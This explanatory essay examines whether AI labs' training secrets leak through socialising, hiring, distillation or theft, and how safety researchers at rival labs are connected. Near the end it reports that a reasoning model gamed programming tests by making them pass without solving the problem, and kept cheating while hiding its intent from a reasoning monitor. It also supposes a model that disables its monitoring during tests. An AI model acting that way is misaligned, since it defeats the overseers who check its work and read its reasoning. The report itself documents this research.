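| xAI against Li | Source code allegedly copied to a personal account | Li | Court order kept him from joining OpenAI until xAI confirmed deletion |
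| xAI against OpenAI | Job moves, allegedly copied files, a presentation to recruiters | OpenAI, allegedly | Dismissed for good in June 2026 |
| Apple against OpenAI | Job interviews, an unreturned laptop, allegedly copied files | OpenAI, allegedly | Undecided; OpenAI has agreed not to use the disputed secrets meanwhile |
| OpenAI's accusation against Apple | Files allegedly sent to personal accounts, then a job move | Apple, allegedly | Undecided; Apple says it found no evidence |
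| Thinking Machines departures | Job moves | OpenAI | Brandom reports no theft |
| OpenAI's employee forum, 2023 | Hacking | A hacker | OpenAI told its staff but not the public |
| Claude Code's source, 2026 | Accidental release | Anyone who obtained the code | An error by Anthropic |

None of the eight cases, as reported, involves a party, a shared home or a romance, though one of them, Apple's suit, involves two former colleagues who may have been friends. The best-known allegation about a party is the disputed one about Aschenbrenner and OpenAI's GPUs, which never reached a court.

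### Why talk rarely becomes a court case

Prosecutors could say that Ding began uploading files on 21 May 2022 because computers record uploads. OpenAI likewise said that some of the files allegedly taken from it left just after midnight, Singapore time, on the employee's last day. Apple can quote Liu's messages because it found them on a former colleague's work laptop. If he had told her the same things over a drink, Apple would need one of them to repeat the conversation, and both would have good reason to keep quiet.

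Ding's case also suggests that a company might notice very little. Although Google had the records, he uploaded files for about a year and kept his job for months afterwards. A company that can miss the copying of thousands of pages is very unlikely to detect a secret shared in conversation at someone's home.

Even if an employer found out, it would have trouble winning a case. Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?* explains that under US law a company must identify a specific trade secret, prove that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and show that the information was valuable because the public didn't know it. The company must also prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant acquired the secret improperly, or disclosed or used it without permission.

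Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells a friend at Anthropic that an unusually high clip ratio worked in a recent training run. To win a trade secret case against the researcher, OpenAI would have to show what the researcher said and that other labs didn't already know it. To win against Anthropic too, it would also need evidence that Anthropic had acquired or used the information. Showing that the friend knew it would probably not be enough, because courts applying California law don't treat mere possession of a secret as misappropriation or assume that employees will inevitably use what they know, according to Beck Reed Riden.

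If Aschenbrenner was right about parties, such a case would be even harder. A lab whose employees regularly discussed a method with outsiders would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the method secret. Once enough people at rival labs had heard about the method, it might no longer count as a secret. So there could be a great deal of party talk without any lawsuits about it.

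Courts can infer without direct evidence that a company used a secret, but the usual clues are better at revealing copied material than ideas. Beck Reed Riden discusses one case in which a company's design software had the same odd bugs as a competitor's, which suggested that somebody had copied the code. In another, a self-driving car company demonstrated advanced abilities only ten weeks after an employee left a rival to work on them. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time.

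An engineer who has only heard an idea has to write new code, so the code won't contain the other lab's bugs. Unusual speed is also hard to recognise in AI, because several labs release better models every few months and may have been working on the same idea already. The law firm thinks it might be impossible to tell from outside whether even a stolen file had contributed to a model, and a remark would be harder to trace.

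Lawsuits are also a biased sample because companies choose when to sue. A lab may prefer to dismiss an employee quietly, as OpenAI did with Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak that he disputes. Suing a competitor can bring accusations in return, as Apple found. Companies that do sue tend to have an unusually valuable secret, strong evidence or a bitter rivalry, such as the long one between Musk and Altman. Two labs on better terms might never go to court over a leak between friends.

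Ding had worked on Google's systems for years and still copied thousands of pages, while Li allegedly took an entire code base. This is weak evidence that people need information from other labs that they can't simply remember or pick up in conversation, since otherwise the two would have had less reason to take such a risk. It fits Lambert's view that ideas move easily and code does not. But the table would not include someone who left with only a few good ideas in their head.

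### How much could stay hidden

The chance that no leak through conversation has led to a public case depends on how many leaks there were and how often one leads to a case. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one in 500 does. If there were 150 such leaks over three years (about one a week), the chance of no public case would be 0.998^150, or about 74%. With 1,500 leaks over the same period, it would be about 5%.

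If one leak in 10,000 becomes public, the chance that 1,500 leaks have all stayed hidden rises to 86%. Nobody knows the real rate, but it could easily be that low, since most such leaks would have only two witnesses. The lack of known cases is therefore consistent with dozens of leaks a year, and perhaps with hundreds.

We also can't judge from the legal record how valuable those leaks were. A useless rumour would be as hard to prove as a warning that saves a rival two months of failed experiments. In a city full of researchers from competing labs, a high-level idea could spread to all of them within weeks without any company having enough evidence to sue.

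Regular transfers of code, training data or long internal documents between friends would be much harder to hide, because they leave the same traces as Ding's uploads. Some would go undetected for a while, as his did. But if many employees shared files this way, we would expect investigations or lawsuits to have revealed at least a few cases by now between friends, housemates or partners at rival labs.

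An organised exchange of secrets among dozens of people at two labs would also be unlikely to stay hidden for years, even if they shared the secrets only in conversation. Friends fall out, couples separate and employees change companies, and any of them might tell an employer or a journalist. They would also probably make arrangements by message, which investigators could later find, whereas two friends who occasionally say too much would have nothing to arrange.

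Courts have hardly looked for either kind of exchange. Ding's prosecutors were investigating one man and his companies, and Lin dismissed xAI's suit without deciding whether OpenAI had used any stolen code. The forensic copies in Apple's case may reveal a lot about what 14 OpenAI employees kept or sent, but Apple is looking for secrets about its devices and has no reason to search for training methods.

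## Does the speed at which rivals catch up show that secrets leak?

Leaks through conversation may seldom show up in court records, but they could still affect what the labs release. AI companies often match one another's advances within months, even when the first company has kept its method secret, and some people infer that the methods must be spreading. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence ahead" between labs and between countries, because the labs had stopped publishing. He thought a few American labs would end up far in front unless their secrets leaked immediately. If the labs have stayed close together, one might conclude that the secrets did leak.

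Rivals catching up quickly points to leaks only if leaks explain it better than the alternatives do. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, are a good test because several companies built them within a year and some of them explained how.

### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and included graphs showing accuracy rising with more training and with more time to think. On a 2024 American maths competition, the older GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on a single attempt, o1-preview about 45%, and the full o1 model about 74%.

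OpenAI published the high-level idea and reported that it worked, but didn't describe the algorithm, the training problems or the settings. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Three months earlier, Aschenbrenner had listed reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data as the likely next step after ordinary language models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's review of his forecasts, quotes him imagining a model that used "millions of tokens to think" about hard problems, and credits him with predicting a kind of model that didn't exist yet. He had left OpenAI only two months before he published, so he may have known more than most readers about where its research was heading. But he also had public grounds for the prediction, since he told Patel about a paper on game-playing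 AI in which extra thinking time could replace some of the training. Either way, a researcher in Hangzhou could read the idea in his essay without knowing anyone in San Francisco.

Other companies soon released their own reasoning models. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, lists two Chinese models in its bibliography, Kimi k1.5, dated January 2025, and QwQ-32B, dated March 2025.

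| Release | Model | Company and base | What the company published about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI, San Francisco | The use of large-scale reinforcement learning, with graphs of the results |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google, Mountain View and London | No detailed recipe |
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek, Hangzhou | The algorithm, rewards and training stages, along with the model weights |
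| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI, Beijing | A paper on scaling up reinforcement learning |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, San Francisco | No detailed recipe |
| March 2025 | QwQ-32B | Alibaba, Hangzhou | A blog post that named reinforcement learning |
| June 2025 | Magistral | Mistral, Paris | The algorithm, data filtering and failed experiments, along with the smaller model's weights |

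DeepSeek had already shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model solved 79.8% of the problems in the same maths competition, slightly more than o1 if the two companies tested their models in the same way.

OpenAI had worked on o1 long before the launch, so the gap between releases doesn't show how long DeepSeek needed to catch up. Rumours about OpenAI's Q-Star project were circulating in late 2023. If Q-Star was the beginning of o1, as Lambert thinks, DeepSeek may have been more than a year behind OpenAI's research, even though it was only four months behind its product. That would make R1 less surprising and give us less reason to suspect a leak.

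Cost also affects how fast rivals catch up, because a company can copy a cheap step quickly once it knows that the step works. It took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to reach GPT-4's level, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on one set of unusual programming tasks. DeepSeek took four months to follow o1-preview. Matching GPT-4 meant pre-training an enormous model, while DeepSeek already had a strong one in DeepSeek-V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that turning it into R1 cost only about $294,000 in computing, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

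### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time since the best closed model first scored as well as today's best open-weight model. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the lag also roughly shows how far China is behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated three months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave a wider range in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give newer estimates, but only for cyber skills,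 such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, using other organisations' data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average general ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tests | 6–7 months |

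Open-weight models have been gaining ground on AISI's cyber tests, where the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But the real lag in general ability may be longer than Epoch's four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the lag closer to eight months. The private tests could overstate the gap, however, because testers often run open-weight models through outside services that may make them perform worse.

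None of these estimates shows how a company caught up, since two models can get the same score after quite different training. We can also learn little from them about gossip between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are both closed. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and on these estimates they are months ahead. Either the secrets got out or he overestimated how much keeping them would help.

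### Five other ways to catch up

The simplest alternative to leaks is independent discovery, in which two groups reach the same method without either learning it from the other. Patel suggested this when he interviewed Aschenbrenner, saying "the tech tree implies that a certain thing is next", a term from strategy games in which each invention makes others possible. By 2024, researchers had language models that could work through a problem in steps, programs that could check the answers, and the example of AlphaGo, which became superhuman at the board game Go partly by playing itself. Several groups could see that these might fit together. Aschenbrenner half agreed. He said the answer would probably look "somewhat obvious in retrospect", but he expected the details to take a lot of work.

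DeepSeek's history supports Patel. The company published GRPO, the learning algorithm behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for maths, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that a model rewarded only for correct results starts to write long chains of reasoning. The paper doesn't date that finding. OpenAI's launch may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more people and chips on the project, in which case the discovery was only partly independent.

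Published research explains Mistral's model well. *Magistral* (2025), the French company's paper, says DeepSeek gave the field "crucial insights" into the training recipe. Mistral used GRPO with changes taken from several other published papers. It dropped the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version, and found that it had to tune the upper clip limit carefully, between 0.26 and 0.28, whereas DeepSeek used a clip ratio of 10 for R1. Mistral evidently took the general method from the literature and worked out at least some of the settings itself.

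Mistral also had to build its own training system and cut about 700,000 maths problems down to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. Magistral came out five months after R1, although Mistral may have started before reading DeepSeek's paper. If a capable company needed months with a detailed paper, someone who heard only a sentence or two at a party would probably need longer.

Hiring could explain much of the convergence among American labs, which recruit many of each other's researchers. Outsiders can sometimes check this, because job moves are public. If a lab released a reasoning model soon after hiring someone from the o1 team, the hire would be an obvious possible explanation. DeepSeek is not publicly known to have made such a hire.

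Distillation, which OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected in R1's case, doesn't require an insider. DeepSeek told its paper's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American. But DeepSeek didn't publish its training data, and it acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be certain that DeepSeek's account was complete, but other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested to him that the method was good enough without copied examples. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, the part a competitor would most want to copy.

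Distillation may matter more for later models. In 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million conversations with its models through more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a list of links kept by the writer Gwern. Uneven ability is one possible sign of distillation, since a model trained on another's answers may do well on common tasks and badly on unusual ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's newest model was much worse than leading American models at attacking software, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model can also do badly at such attacks because its developer hasn't trained it for them.

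The fifth alternative explanation is that someone stole files, as happened in the Ding case. Code theft can leave evidence such as copied bugs and upload records, but nobody has publicly presented either for R1.

Most of these explanations predict that rivals will catch up quickly. Suppose rivals would catch up within six months 90% of the time if secrets leaked socially, and 70% of the time if they didn't. A reader who thought such a leak was 30% likely should raise that to only about 36% after seeing a rival catch up that fast. The percentages are invented, but catching up quickly is weak evidence of a leak whenever it is likely to happen without one.

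The same odd, unpublished setting turning up at two labs would be much better evidence of a leak than catch-up speed. If OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted one within weeks, and nobody had moved between them, a conversation between employees would be a strong candidate for the cause. Outsiders can compare the clip ratios of DeepSeek and Mistral because both companies published them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such settings, so only their own staff could make the comparison that matters most here.

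### Did the labs in San Francisco catch up first?

If parties mattered a lot, a lab in San Francisco should learn OpenAI's methods sooner than one in Hangzhou, Paris or London. The release dates don't show this. Anthropic, in the same city as OpenAI, released its reasoning model five months after o1-preview and a month after DeepSeek's R1. Google released its model before Anthropic and DeepSeek, but it has researchers in both the Bay Area and London, so we can't attribute its speed to either location. Mistral was the slowest company in the table, which is consistent with distance from San Francisco mattering, but it also had much less money than Google or Anthropic, and DeepSeek was just as far away.

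Meta's case counts against the view that parties are important, because being near them was not enough for its model to succeed. Its researchers work close enough to San Francisco to have heard what people were saying there, but Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, months after DeepSeek's R1, according to Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025).

Release dates are an imperfect test because a lab may hold back a finished model to make it safer or cheaper to run, so Anthropic may have had the method well before February 2025. A tip that saved a few weeks of work would also be hidden by labs' differences in money, chips and management. And if spies or travelling friends carried secrets from San Francisco to China, as Aschenbrenner feared, Hangzhou's distance from the parties would matter less. The dates are therefore evidence that gossip doesn't give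 local labs a large advantage, but they can't rule out a small one.

### Why would Meta pay $100 million for party talk?

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth up to $100 million. Sceptics could fairly argue that he would have had less reason to do this if Meta could learn the researchers' secrets at parties. One recruit who had spoken with Zuckerberg told Dow Jones that Meta wanted a "transfusion from the country's top AI labs". But Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, wrote publicly that they "did not get 100M".

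The timing supports the sceptics. By the summer of 2025 anyone could read how DeepSeek had trained R1, so Meta can't have been paying for the high-level idea behind reasoning models. It presumably wanted people who could make such methods work on its own systems and come up with new ones. One person described what the best researchers know as "tribal knowledge", and Dow Jones calls it almost impossible to replicate.

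But the offers were fairly small compared with Meta's planned spending on AI. If Zuckerberg had paid $100 million to each member of the team of about 50 he wanted, the total would have been $5 billion, or about 7% of the roughly $70 billion that Meta planned to invest in AI that year. A researcher who helped Meta use the rest of that money slightly better could be worth the price even if some of their ideas were already common gossip. Hiring them also deprives a competitor of their work.

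According to Dow Jones, researchers from rival labs have shared group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there, looking for clues to the next advance. The article doesn't name a house or a resident, or say that anyone gave away unpublished work. It also describes researchers comparing Meta's offers, deciding together whether to move, and gossiping about the company's chances. So conversation between employees of different labs affected their decisions about joining Meta, but Meta still had to hire them to get what they knew.

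The offers are therefore evidence against the strongest reading of "any SF party", that a competitor could learn everything valuable by listening. High-level ideas could still circulate freely.

### Would investors fund labs that leak?

*Hot Take*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes a similar puzzle about investment. If anyone could steal an AI model as soon as a company had trained it, the company would gain no lasting advantage, and investors should refuse to fund the training. Yet OpenAI was raising $40 billion to build AGI. Someone who doubts that secrets leak could say that investors must believe the labs can protect something valuable.

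The post is mainly about stolen models, which would give a thief a finished product. Someone who steals a training method still needs data, chips, engineers and customers. OpenAI could lose many algorithmic secrets and still make money from ChatGPT because people already use it. Investors may also be satisfied with a lead of a few months if it brings in enough customers.

Investors also fund models that companies intend to give away. DeepSeek and Mistral both released model weights that anyone could download, which *Hot Take* describes as just as mysterious. Companies evidently see ways to profit from AI without keeping every competitor from copying it. Investors also keep funding closed models even though they know that open-weight models tend to match the best of them within months. An investor's return depends little on whether competitors catch up through gossip or through published papers.

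Investors could also be wrong about security, or may not have looked into it closely. Their willingness to pay is some evidence that leaks don't destroy all of a lab's commercial advantage, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often employees reveal a method to friends.

### Did the breakthroughs reach China by mid-2026?

Aschenbrenner forecast that between June 2025 and June 2026, American labs would make key AGI breakthroughs and leak them to the Chinese government. We can now assess that forecast if we treat what China has and how it got it as separate questions.

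He was right that an important breakthrough was close. OpenAI released o1-preview about three months after the essay, roughly half his shortest estimate to Patel for when models that think at length would arrive. It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning of this kind is a key breakthrough for AGI, but it was the first item on his list of what would come next.

He was also right that China would have comparable methods. DeepSeek published one in January 2025, five months before the forecast period began, and Chinese models were only months behind American ones when it ended.

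The claim about leaks is unproven, and R1 is some evidence against it. OpenAI had announced the high-level idea, and DeepSeek already had the learning algorithm. *Situational Awareness* says that without the American breakthroughs China would be "stuck at the data wall". DeepSeek seems to have got past it largely with its own published work. Useful knowledge then went from China to Mistral in Paris and many others. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models so far in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

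*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* goes further and treats R1 as proof that algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering. That is plausible, but R1's release doesn't show where DeepSeek's researchers learned everything they knew. Their paper would look the same even if a private tip had helped them choose which experiment to run first.

The known cases of copying don't support the claim either. Ding took Google's files before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay, and his espionage convictions didn't stand. Anthropic's accusation of distillation falls within the forecast period, but if it is true, Chinese companies took something valuable without permission by querying a released product.

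Part of the forecast can't be checked against public information. American labs have presumably found methods since 2024 that they haven't published, and anyone who stole them would keep the theft secret. Security also changed during the period, although Aschenbrenner had expected it not to improve in time. Dow Jones reported that by June 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked on separate floors with restricted access, often with the blinds drawn. These measures address his complaint about office windows, but they don't prevent researchers from talking outside the office.

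## Do friendships between safety researchers at rival labs leak secrets?

Labs can keep their teams apart in the office, but many of their safety researchers know people at rival labs outside work. Safety researchers study how to control AI systems and prevent their misuse. Those who think a disaster at any lab would hurt everyone have a reason to help a competitor, which an engineer trying to make training cheaper doesn't have.

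### How safety researchers come to know each other

Many safety researchers at rival labs enter the field through the same few programmes. MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, has mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS says it trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. It provides housing and meals, so a fellow whose mentor works at OpenAI may spend weeks eating with one whose mentor works at Anthropic.

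Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, also brings established researchers together. According to its *Expression of Interest*, over 200 people from dozens of organisations work there each week, and its alumni have found jobs at places including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Constellation's staff support both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships for outside researchers. OpenAI's first fellows started in September 2026 and can work at Constellation alongside other fellows, as OpenAI (2026) announced.

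The labs limit what their fellows can see. OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic has its fellows work mainly with open-source models and public services. So the fellows have few secrets to give away, but their mentors have more. A mentor who tells a fellow not to bother with an experiment may reveal that the lab has already tried it and failed.

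Two overlapping communities also connect safety researchers. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The rationalists are interested in clear reasoning and AI risk, and their community grew up around the website LessWrong. Goldman reports that Aschenbrenner co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism group. Through that network he got a job at the FTX Future Fund, the charity where he worked with Balwit and William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement.

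Some members of these communities have lived together too. When the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant. He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic, where he later went to work. Nothing suggests he passed on anything confidential, but his case shows how a relationship formed around one lab can become a tie between labs when people change jobs.

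Job moves have the same effect. Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team where Aschenbrenner worked, resigned in May 2024. His was one of a series of departures that Fortune (2024) said might be hollowing out the company's safety work. Anthropic now lists him as a possible mentor for its fellows. OpenAI dissolved his old team the month he resigned and two more safety-related teams by February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

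Some of these people know about much more than safety. Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired at the same time as Aschenbrenner, worked on reasoning and had also worked on the safety team, according to The Information. Aschenbrenner's former roommate Sholto Douglas is now a technical lead for scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic. A friendship that began with a shared concern about safety can therefore connect people who know how their labs train their best models.

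### Why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner

The Information first reported the two dismissals in April 2024, citing one person who knew about them. OpenAI accused both men of leaking, but the reporters couldn't establish what information was involved. Nearly all the public detail comes from Aschenbrenner, who gave his account to Patel that June.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told employees he had leaked information, and explained what it meant only after he and others pressed for an answer. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had spent a day writing in 2023, about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, which he sent to three researchers outside OpenAI for feedback. He didn't tell Patel who they were or where they worked, so we don't know whether any worked for a competitor.

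He said he had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it, and had removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still contained a link to internal slides, but the outside researchers couldn't open it. When he asked OpenAI which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

Aschenbrenner didn't think that was a secret. In mid-2023 OpenAI had publicly given his team a four-year planning horizon, to mid-2027, and he said Altman talked about such dates in public all the time. This is a good answer about the date but a less convincing one about the rest of the line, because a public goal for 2027 doesn't show whether the company has a schedule for preparing for AGI.

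He also said that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal" at OpenAI. He told Patel that he spoke to a few dozen former colleagues after his dismissal and that they all thought it was "insane", though people who disagreed may have been less likely to talk to him or to say so. If he was right that such sharing was normal, OpenAI punished him for something other employees did freely. But management may not have approved of the practice, and outsiders would need to see the document and the company's rules at the time to judge whether he broke them.

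OpenAI found the document by searching Aschenbrenner's digital files after a lawyer had questioned him. He had shared it from his work account, which he offered as evidence that he wasn't hiding anything. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received it. It objected to how he had engaged on policy too, including telling someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project. He considered such conversations well within OpenAI's norms. As he described them, none of these accusations involved a training method. According to Goldman, the alleged remark about GPUs at a holiday party wasn't the reason for his dismissal.

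He believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was his memo about its weak protection against foreign theft. He first showed the memo to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him an official warning. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the document led to dismissal rather than a warning because he had already been warned about the memo.

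OpenAI disputes this. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". The two accounts may be closer than they look, since OpenAI could have objected to how he raised his concerns and not to the concerns themselves. But if he is right about what he was told, the memo still contributed to the decision.

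It is also unclear which security incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times connected his memo with the hacking of OpenAI's employee forum in early 2023. Bourgeois said the company had dealt with that incident and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined, according to CryptoSlate. OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack in April 2023, months before the company announced his team. That doesn't fit his account of writing a memo a few weeks before an incident, so he may have meant another one. A footnote to Patel's transcript says an item once linked there wasn't the incident he meant, but doesn't identify the right one.

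Aschenbrenner also suspected a political motive. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who didn't sign a letter supporting Altman's return. The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner says the lawyer asked what he had been doing during those events and whether his team was loyal to the company. OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment on his account, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

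Even if Aschenbrenner's account is entirely true, the document shows how easily safety work can involve commercial secrets. He was writing about preparedness, but his internal version mentioned a future cluster, and a competitor would like to know how much computing power OpenAI plans to have. He says he decided alone what to remove. He seems to have removed the most sensitive part, but another employee might have missed it or not thought it mattered.

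The incident is also hard to reconcile with *Situational Awareness*, in which he recommended two months later that researchers work in rooms built for classified information. Under those conditions, they could hardly send their own documents to three outsiders on their own judgement. Aschenbrenner could reply that he wanted strict protection for training methods and model weights, not for general ideas about safety. But somebody would still have to decide which documents contained only general ideas, and he and OpenAI couldn't agree about one line.

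### What the labs share openly

Labs also cooperate with their employers' approval, and in these cases it is easier to see what passes between them.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for safety problems and published the results. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its models for the other, and each used its own tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests.

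Each lab therefore learned about weaknesses in a competitor's products and something about how that competitor tests for them. Neither had to reveal model weights, training data or the method behind a model. They cooperated even though, at around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

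In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and checking it for signs of planned cheating or harm. They warned that future training methods could make this reasoning harder to read or less truthful, and asked developers to take that into account. The paper gave rival labs a shared argument and a list of research questions without disclosing anyone's unpublished training settings.

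Its authors may well have told each other more while writing it. To judge whether a training method would make a model's reasoning unreadable, it helps to know which methods the labs are considering. The paper doesn't show that anyone shared confidential information, but a joint project gives researchers from several companies a good reason to discuss subjects very close to their confidential work.

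The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees signed, required much less technical exchange. A signature shows what someone thinks about the pace of AI development, not how their employer trains models. But it may help people with similar views at different labs find one another. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's employees also resembled Anthropic's in their political donations that summer.

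### The case for letting safety work spread

One argument for letting safety research move freely between labs is that the public is exposed to every company's models. If Anthropic finds a better way to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, people are safer when OpenAI and Google use it too. Keeping the method secret might win Anthropic some customers, but would leave competitors' models easier to misuse.

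Strict secrecy also slows safety research. Much of this research consists of testing the most capable models and trying to make their safeguards fail. A lab that lets fewer employees use those models protects them better but gets less of this testing. Researchers may also need approval for each experiment and have fewer colleagues to discuss the results with. If an experiment takes five working days, a researcher can run 52 in a year of 260 working days, but only 37 if each one also requires a two-day wait for permission. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could do other work during some of the waiting, but nobody has published a good measurement of it.

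Weak security also undermines safety. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, and someone who gets into a lab's systems might tamper with the software that monitors its models. Safety researchers therefore have reason to support security even when it gets in their way. It would make sense to protect the models and systems closely while making it easy to publish findings that don't help an attacker.

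Trust between researchers at rival labs could matter most in an emergency. Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher discovers that a new model has learned to disable its monitoring during tests. They could call a friend at Anthropic, who could check Anthropic's models for the same behaviour that day. A request that had to go through executives and lawyers at both companies might take weeks. The friends would also be more likely to believe each other, since neither would suspect the other of trying to slow down a competitor.

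There is no well-known case of such a call preventing an accident, so the benefit is about as hard to document as the leaks. An official channel between safety teams could serve much of the same purpose and give both companies a record of what their employees shared. But employees would probably use it more readily if they already knew their counterparts.

Some activists hope that informal contact could achieve even more. In 2026 Dony Christie, a community organiser, held a picnic about AI risk in a San Francisco park, chosen because it lies between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* that he hoped people from the labs might "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came from start-ups, large technology companies, non-profits and activist groups, but Marketplace names nobody from either lab. Even if some did come, friends from rival labs couldn't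 commit their employers to anything at a picnic, and could at most find out that people at the other company would also like to slow down.

### Can safety findings be kept apart from commercial secrets?

The opposing view is that friends who share safety findings will also share commercial secrets, because the same finding is often both. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Aschenbrenner told Patel that alignment teams, which try to make AI systems do what people want, developed the technique at OpenAI and other labs.

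In 2017 safety researchers including Dario Amodei at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind jointly published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. About 900 of these choices were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula defining one.

OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Aschenbrenner described the gain as "like a 100x model size win" on human preference ratings. The technique also made it possible to turn a system that only continued text into a useful chatbot.

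This history supports the people who want safety methods to spread, because publication gave every lab a practical way to make models follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. But any competitor that adopted the technique for safety also got its commercial benefit. If OpenAI had kept the technique secret, a well-meaning safety researcher who explained it to a friend at another lab, perhaps in a few sentences, would have given away one of the company's most valuable ideas.

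In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote about this plan in its reasoning. A weaker model that read the reasoning caught about 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with about 60% when it saw only the first model's actions. The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, and it continued to cheat but often stopped mentioning it.

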